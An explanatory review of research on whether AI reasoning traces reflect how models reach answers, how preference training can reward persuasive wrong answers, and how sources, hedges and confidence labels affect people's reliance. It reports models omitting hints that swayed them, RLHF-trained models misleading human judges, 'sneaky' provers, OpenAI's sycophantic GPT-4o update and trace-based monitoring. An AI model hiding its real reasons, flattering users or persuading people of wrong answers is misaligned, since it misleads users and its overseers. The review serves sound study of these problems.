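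To find such cases, they took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have affected it. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces, and in one setting for 60%. They also generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. For Google's small Gemma 3 model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. Generating more traces made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in a visual marker.

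The 90% sounds more reassuring than it is for someone who sees one trace. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A reader who saw a single trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the trace false. But whatever we call the omission, someone deciding whether to accept C may most need to know about a professor's unsupported opinion.

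The more often a model mentions the hints that sway it, the more a trace that mentions no hint should reassure a reader. Suppose hints sway 20 of 100 answers, and traces mention only hints that swayed the answer. If the model mentions a quarter of the hints that sway it, 95 traces mention no hint, and 15 of those answers (16%) were still swayed by one. The reader has learned very little, since the risk was 20% before she read the trace. If the model mentions nine in ten of the hints that sway it, 82 traces mention no hint, and only 2 of those answers (about 2%) were swayed by one.

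### What readers perceive

People seem to have little sense of which parts of a reasoning trace the model used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from traces by R1 and Qwen-3 and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four candidate sentences the later one depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

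The test may be harder than what most readers need to do. In one example, a model is working out how far James runs in a week, and the later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depends on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model continued with a different sentence, but this doesn't show that its final answer would have changed. A reader could fail to predict the order of a model's remarks and still see which numbers the answer depends on. The result is still a reason not to read a trace like a person's account of their thinking, because the sentences that look important may not be the ones that shape what follows.

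Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice deliberately false explanations in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing headlines with a model's help. Each suggestion came with no explanation, an ordinary one, or one that the team had told the model to make up. When people rated the suggestions one at a time, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ reliably between the three types. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they trusted those with false explanations less.

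Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to ordinary use. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the ordinary explanations were faithful, so the study compared deliberately false explanations with ones of unknown faithfulness. People may also have ranked the false explanations lower because these were visibly less relevant or less convincing, rather than because they detected a false account of the model's reasoning.

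Readers can even prefer an account that no model used. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated reasoning for questions about who worked where at the same time. Each person saw one of four kinds: raw R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations of them by GPT-4o mini, or short traces that a program assembled from the type of question and the relevant fact. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

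| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the different kinds of reasoning. Three answered most accurately after training on R1 traces, the kind that people found hardest to interpret. People rated the program's traces highest, although no model had generated them while solving the problem. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also rated raw traces the least helpful for understanding the model.

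The study groups its questions about gaps and consistency with the facts under "faithfulness". Those questions measure whether the reasoning seems complete and sound. Participants couldn't judge whether the reasoning reflected what the model had done, so a high score doesn't show that it did.

### Whether traces are thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers and companies should stop treating traces as thoughts. The training method behind R1 rewards correct final answers and does not check the steps before them, so it does not ensure that those steps are valid. A human who writes "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but they argue that when a model generates the word, the only change for its next step is one more word in its input.

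Kambhampati and colleagues' best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included a record of a standard search procedure, so the team could check every step of the models' own traces. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The team then trained models on examples that paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. These models found paths about as well as those trained on the right records, and accuracy fell only when the training data mixed right and swapped records. The team suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may help a model more than their meaning does.

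Results on ordinary questions are less consistent. When Bhambri and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on false traces with correct answers, it got 64% of the questions about overlapping jobs right, compared with 53% after training on correct traces. On questions that people had asked Bing, it got 20% right after training on false traces and 26% after training on correct ones. These experiments show that a model can learn to give right answers after meaningless traces. They don't show that the traces of large commercial models are meaningless, since those models learned from vast amounts of human argument. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages in traces may correspond to reasoning, but think the match may be accidental and that users can't rely on it.

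They also cite Palod and colleagues' exam study as evidence that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but that study's figures don't support this.

The main reply is that a trace can be useful evidence without being an accurate account of the model's thinking. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that traces can remain highly informative for monitoring even if they are not fully faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They consider traces neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model, and want researchers to verify that traces are faithful before relying on them. They would still use traces for communication and monitoring.

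Gema and colleagues measured how much a reasoning trace helps a monitor detect answers tailored to the user. They had GPT-5.6-Luna read exchanges and score how far each answer had been tailored. With the trace, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the user's leaning was in her message, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. Traces thus contained some evidence of tailoring, but most of what the monitors could detect was already in the question and the answer. Traces may be more useful for detecting other behaviour, such as the use of a stolen answer key. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

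The two sides disagree less about what an individual reader should do than the titles of their papers suggest. If the stated reason for choosing C in a trace is that a professor said so, the reader has good reason to check C. If the trace contains only a tidy argument for C, neither side thinks she should accept C on that basis alone.

### When a reader needs faithfulness

A person deciding whether to accept one answer may not need to know how the model reached it. She can check a path through a maze by following it, however the model found it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations that let people quickly verify a proposed solution can help them make better decisions than either they or the AI would make alone. A physicist who checks the calculus derivation for the falling ball will know that 20 metres per second is right, even though the model took the number from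 a teacher's note.

This works when the argument proves its conclusion, but less well when it weighs evidence, because the reader then also depends on how the model selected that evidence. Suppose a model recommends one of two job candidates and lists three true facts in her favour. If the model considered everything in both applications and chose her because of these facts, they are good evidence for the choice. If a line in the prompt had already settled the choice, the model could have found three true facts about either candidate, so the list is almost no evidence that she is better. A manager could verify every fact without noticing which of these had happened.

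Faithfulness also matters to anyone who will use the model again. A sound derivation for a 20-metre drop shows that this answer is right, but only a faithful account of how the model reached it would show whether the model has a method that also works at 45 metres.

The physics reader wants to use the page of working to judge an answer she can't check. If she knew the working was faithful, she would know that the model used the equation on the page, but not whether that equation suits the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from verifying the solution itself, and that a third party can do this when the user can't. A teacher with the answer key could do it for her.

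## What happens when models are trained on raters' approval

Raters often judge work they can't check. Developers turn the raters' choices into a score and train the model to raise it, which can reward anything that sways raters, not only accuracy.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and proceed in four steps:

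1. The model generates two answers to the same question.
2. A rater reads both and marks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices. Given a question and an answer, it returns a single number, the reward.
4. The first model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

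In the fourth step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, because asking people about every answer would be too slow and expensive.

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r is an answer's reward, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training finds the rewards that best fit the raters' choices. With only two answers and many raters, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

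r_A − r_B = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B).

Nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is correct. Correctness raises the reward only if it affects what raters choose.

Suppose raters compare two answers about a ball's speed when it lands after a 45-metre drop. One is just the correct number, 30 metres per second, and the other is a page of confident working that ends with the wrong number, 45. A quarter of the raters spot the error and choose the correct answer. The rest can't tell which is right, and 80% of them prefer the page of working. The wrong answer then wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

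The fourth step can turn this modest majority into near unanimity. Developers usually include a penalty, with a weight β, for moving too far from the original model. In theory, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in reward / β). Suppose the model originally gives the plain right answer 70% of the time and the persuasive wrong one 30%. If β is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 0.43 to

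0.43 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 25,

so the model now gives the wrong answer 96% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, it would do so 49% of the time.

But the model might also be able to write an equally confident page that reaches the right answer, 30. When raters compare it with the wrong page, the quarter who spot the error choose the right page and the others split evenly, so the right page wins 62.5% of the time and earns the highest reward of the three answers. Training on these preferences therefore favours a confident, persuasive page in every case, with the right answer if the model can find it and a wrong one if it can't.

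### What ratings reward besides accuracy

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how different errors affect people's ratings of a text. They used 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the texts by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it too, but much less.

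Raters may care about facts but fail to notice errors, and an error that nobody notices can't lower a score. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement), probably because facts take effort to check. Whether raters miss errors or disregard them hardly matters for training, because the reward model learns only from the scores.

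In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in ordinary ones, and fewer in cautious texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but crowdworkers marked more. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements are an imperfect standard.

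Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the quality score, but this doesn't show that assertiveness causes high scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may account for part of the correlation. The evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive is weaker still. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but it differed from them in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

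### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards have far more data. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike, and the ranking changed.

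Style is associated with votes in later analyses, but the aspects that matter most differ between them. The table shows the coefficients from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) and from *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison of ten models.

| | Length | Lists | Bold text | Headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| RSI Arena | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.22 | no effect |

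A coefficient of 0.24 means that if two answers are otherwise equal, one extra unit of length on the analysis's scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes, and controlling for style reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 rating points to 208.

Length and formatting are hard to separate because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) tried to separate them using about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Many of the associations with votes overlapped, but those for bold text and varied vocabulary held up best.

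A longer answer may cover something the shorter one left out, and a list can make instructions easier to follow, so voters who prefer them aren't necessarily making mistakes. These analyses also don't record whether the answers were right. But Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them judge accuracy, so some of the advantage of longer answers is probably undeserved.

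Citations are a better test, because researchers can check whether a cited page supports the claim. In *Search Arena* (2025), where models searched the web before answering, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 in predicting users' votes, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. A model trained on these votes would be rewarded nearly as much for adding an irrelevant citation as for adding a supporting one.

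In *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, people comparing answers to questions about scientific literature preferred citations that supported the claims. Length also affected votes less than in *Search Arena*, with a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that human judges of research answers penalised citations that didn't match the reference list, although a difference in length still shifted the win rate by 21.4%.

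In *SocialArena* (2026), which compared models at role-playing, the longer answer won only 51% of the time. Its judges followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have made them less susceptible to style. But the answers were also short and had little formatting, so the study can't show how much these rules contributed.

### When approval rose and accuracy did not

Leaderboards show what raters prefer, but not how training on those preferences changes a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small, long-outdated models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about seven billion parameters.

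Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The team trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments (the task-specific reward) and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward). The team also trained DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests.

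The team then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
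|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first two rows can be used to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If correctness stayed the same, each additional approval of a wrong output added an error, and each additional approval of a right output removed one. The rise in approved wrong outputs, as a share of all outputs, is then half the sum of the changes in the two rows. For programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2 ≈ 14.4 points, which is all of the extra approval. For questions with the general reward, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, it is 10.8 points, which is more than the whole increase in approval, so people must also have approved fewer right answers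 than before.

Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Readers' comments suggest that the original Llama 2 sometimes started arguing for one option and ended with the other, while the trained versions argued consistently and supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. Students' comments suggest that the trained DeepSeek-Coder wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the full set.

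### Objections to the experiment

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. Llama 2 received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. In the rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

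In terms of the earlier example, Llama 2 usually could not find the persuasive right answer, so it could only improve its arguments.

Chandna and colleagues switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement required access to the full passages.

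This is a serious objection to treating the result as typical of preference training, but the rerun covered only one of the three cases. It also involved no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would have found the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before. The problems with the programming experiment were milder. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics themselves doubt that this explains most of the effect there. No one seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment with a newer model.

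The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that developers with less computing power often shorten inputs, and that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters can't check a long source for every answer. The second point is partly persuasive, since many raters do judge work they can't check. But their paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation. The experiment is best read as evidence of what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its judges can't recognise it. It is unknown how often commercial training meets both conditions.

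### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term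 feedback.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

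Asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to detect that it has become too flattering. If the thumbs-up signal pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, test users liked it partly because it flattered them. The fault became clear only after a wider release and two days of monitoring, which included user feedback. Approval signals can therefore still reveal problems, especially when people have had time to see the consequences or to complain in their own words.

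The case is weaker evidence about factual accuracy. OpenAI describes excessive agreement and emotional validation, but doesn't describe people accepting more wrong answers. It published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. ChatGPT's users also differ from paid raters because they judge replies about their own lives and may enjoy being told they are right.

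### Training for solutions people can check

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

A model trained at first only to reach the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

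The team then trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the smaller model, the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. At the start of each round, the team trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those the prover had written in earlier rounds. Because they learned from solutions that had fooled their predecessors, later verifiers became harder to fool.

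Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those the prover wrote before training, and far more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result for people, though the rewritten solution would no longer record how the first model found the answer.

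People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose errors grew subtler, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, according to the paper. The two trends leave some doubt about whether people became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If contractors had merely become more willing to accept solutions, they would also have scored better on the helpful ones, which were increasingly correct, and worse on the sneaky ones, which were meant to be wrong. Separate acceptance rates for the helpful model's right and wrong solutions would settle this.

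The verifier's approval was part of the reward, as raters' approval is in RLHF. The important differences are that the helpful prover also had to be correct, and that the verifier trained on convincing wrong solutions to problems with known answers. When the team rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not change reliably from round to round, though this result too comes from a flawed pilot study. The method also requires an answer key, and the team tried it only on arithmetic.

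### Rewards that need no rater

When a computer can check an answer, developers don't need raters or reward models. A program can compare a number with an answer key, run code against tests or verify a formal proof. DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way, and the approach has since become central to training models for mathematics and programming. Developers seldom publish how much of a model's training uses each kind of reward, so the shift is hard to measure.

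Wen and colleagues also trained their models on true correctness, using answer keys and full sets of tests. Correctness improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, however, the explanations were unconvincing and often left people unsure. Kirchner and colleagues likewise found that solutions became hard to follow when training rewarded only correct answers. Checkable rewards remove the incentive to persuade, but they don't reward clarity. A developer who then uses raters' preferences to make the explanations more readable brings back the incentive to persuade.

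An automatic check also has to be thorough. The programming model that misled students received no human ratings in training. It learned to pass easy tests because its reward came entirely from two of them.

Many tasks have no such check, because no answer key can establish whether a literature review is balanced, advice suits the person who asked for it, or a condolence letter has the right tone. *SciArena* uses human votes for this reason. A program can confirm that a citation exists, but whether the answer weighs the evidence fairly is a matter of judgement.

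Developers increasingly use other models to make such judgements. This reduces the number of raters they need, but it may not reduce the influence of raters' tastes. In *RSI Arena*, the two benchmarks whose scores correlated best with human votes (0.95 and 0.85) both used a language model to judge chat answers. A model that predicts people's votes this well may also give higher scores to long answers and bold text, as people do. By the summer of 2026, Arena was publishing automatic scores for new models while it waited for human votes, and it had added an adjustment for factual accuracy to its text and search leaderboards. On tasks without an answer key, developers still calibrate their automatic judges against people's preferences.

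## What helps people trust the right answers

Developers can change how a model's answers are presented without changing the model, for example by adding sources, warnings or statements of doubt. Such a change clearly helps if people then accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. Making people more suspicious of every answer doesn't meet that standard, because they would also reject more of the right ones.

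Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%, but also lowers acceptance of right answers from 90% to 70%. Overreliance falls by a third, but people also get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ falls from 1.03 to 0.78), which a study that measured only overreliance would miss. If the model is right nine times in ten, then in every 100 answers people reject 18 more right ones and accept only 2 fewer wrong ones. The warning is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

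### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They recruited 308 people through Prolific to answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta, which included an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the internet themselves. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

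| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones. The team had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

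Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over responses with and without sources. Sources were more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers is too large to be.

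People were most confident when they saw both an explanation and sources, and they rated those responses as the best justified. But adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 percentage points and of right ones by 6.5. The explanation increases the number of correct final answers only if the model is right more than 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the model has to be right at least 80% of the time for the explanation to do more good than harm.

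Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any and about 20% for those shown no links. People who opened a link still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, although the links mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. Participants chose whether to open the links, so part of the difference may be that more careful people opened them. Links in ordinary use can also be irrelevant or invented, and opening those would help much less.

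Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Visible contradictions seem to help people reject wrong answers, though people still accepted most of them. This evidence comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would reject a right answer because of one.

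### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results fit Fok and Weld's argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make good decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Checking the answer with the explanation is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than working the answer out without help.

Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but anyone can check a completed one in a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and that the original numbers are unchanged.

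A model's explanation of a medical opinion is harder to check. The model might attribute a patient's chest pain to acid reflux and list three symptoms that fit. To check this, a reader has to know which other conditions cause the same symptoms and which tests would rule them out. Someone who knows all that could have made the diagnosis herself. The explanation gives anyone else reasons to believe the answer but no easy way to test it.

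Whether a check is worth making also depends on how often the model is wrong. Say the model is right with probability p, accepting a wrong answer costs c, and a check that costs k catches a share q of the errors. If the check never leads her to reject a right answer, it pays when

(1 − p) · q · c > k.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer wastes an hour and checking catches every error. If a model is right 90% of the time, checking an answer saves time on average only if it takes less than six minutes. If the model is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 36 seconds. People who stop checking an accurate model may therefore be sensible, even though they will accept nearly all of its remaining errors. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by making it faster or making errors easier to catch.

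Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They did little when the maze was easy enough to solve without them or when the explanation was hard to follow. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

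The same reasoning explains why sources worked better than explanations in the Theta experiment. People could check the population of Brazil by clicking a link, whereas an explanation without links added more claims that they could not check. The contradictory explanation was an exception because people could check it with a simple division. Interactive displays probably helped students find faulty steps in arithmetic for a similar reason, since the students knew the arithmetic and the displays let them check it faster.

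The physics reader can easily check the units and the numbers, but not whether the equation suits the problem. The choice of equation is the step most likely to be wrong, so a page of working doesn't help her much with it.

### Wording that expresses doubt

A statement of doubt can tell people which answers to check, though it doesn't make those answers easier to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one of these groups, half the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

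| | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges reliably improved accuracy, while the improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But accuracy did not differ reliably between the two hedging groups, so this is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. People were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. The group with no AI had the most correct answers, which makes sense given that the AI was wrong half the time and most people in this group searched the internet instead.

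The team placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. In the first-person group, people accepted 92% of right answers without a hedge and 89% with one. They accepted 56% of wrong answers without a hedge and 48% with one. The d′ is about 1.3 in both cases, so a hedge on a particular answer made people less likely to accept it but no better at telling whether it was right.

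The group as a whole still did better than people who saw no hedges, whose d′ was about 0.76. One likely reason is that hedges prompted people to do their own internet search, which they did for 34% of hedged responses and 23% of the others. They also judged the unhedged responses more accurately than the group that never saw a hedge, perhaps because the hedges had reminded them that the system could be wrong. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, so they need repeating.

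Hedges should help more if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. If people responded to each hedge as they did in this experiment, but the system hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, d′ would be about 1.5 with first-person hedges and 1.6 with impersonal ones. No real system can do this perfectly, since it would have to identify every wrong answer. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that using a model's internal confidence could provide part of the benefit.

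Confidence labels below an answer have the same limitation. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one chatbot conversation about plant care, the dose of a blood pressure drug or the acceleration of a block. The chatbot's answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Most also saw a source label or an indication of high or low confidence, which the team assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

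People who saw a confidence label gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.62. They also gave answers labelled high confidence an average of 3.77 and those labelled low confidence 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings as much as correctness did. The labels had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so they changed how favourably people judged the answers but did not help them tell which were right. The experiment measured opinions rather than reliance, and participants had no chance to learn whether the labels were accurate.

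Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what such labels mean. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the text that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. So even a perfectly accurate label could lead people to skip checks they should make.

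### Matching wording to how people read it

People can respond very differently to phrases that seem similar. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers introduced by many different phrases. They never relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but they relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%, and "I am certain it's" 96%. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of similar phrases could easily change in another sample.

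The same phrase can also have different effects in different conversations. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it. They relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They relied more on answers to calculation questions than on answers about subjects such as law. A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only about two percentage points on average. Developers therefore can't assume that people will read a phrase as the same probability in every conversation.

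Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to match an answer's wording to its chance of being right, allowing for differences in how people read it. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely various readers would think the answer is to be right, given its wording. The result is a range of probabilities with an average, μ.
2. Correct the average, using data on how often answers that sounded this confident were right.
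3. Look up hedging phrases that convey about the corrected level of confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

The second step uses the formula

μ′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)),

where w and b are numbers fitted to the data. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.6, an answer that sounds 95% certain should sound about 70% certain, and one that sounds 60% certain should sound about 40% certain. The method would then replace "definitely" in the first answer with something closer to "probably".

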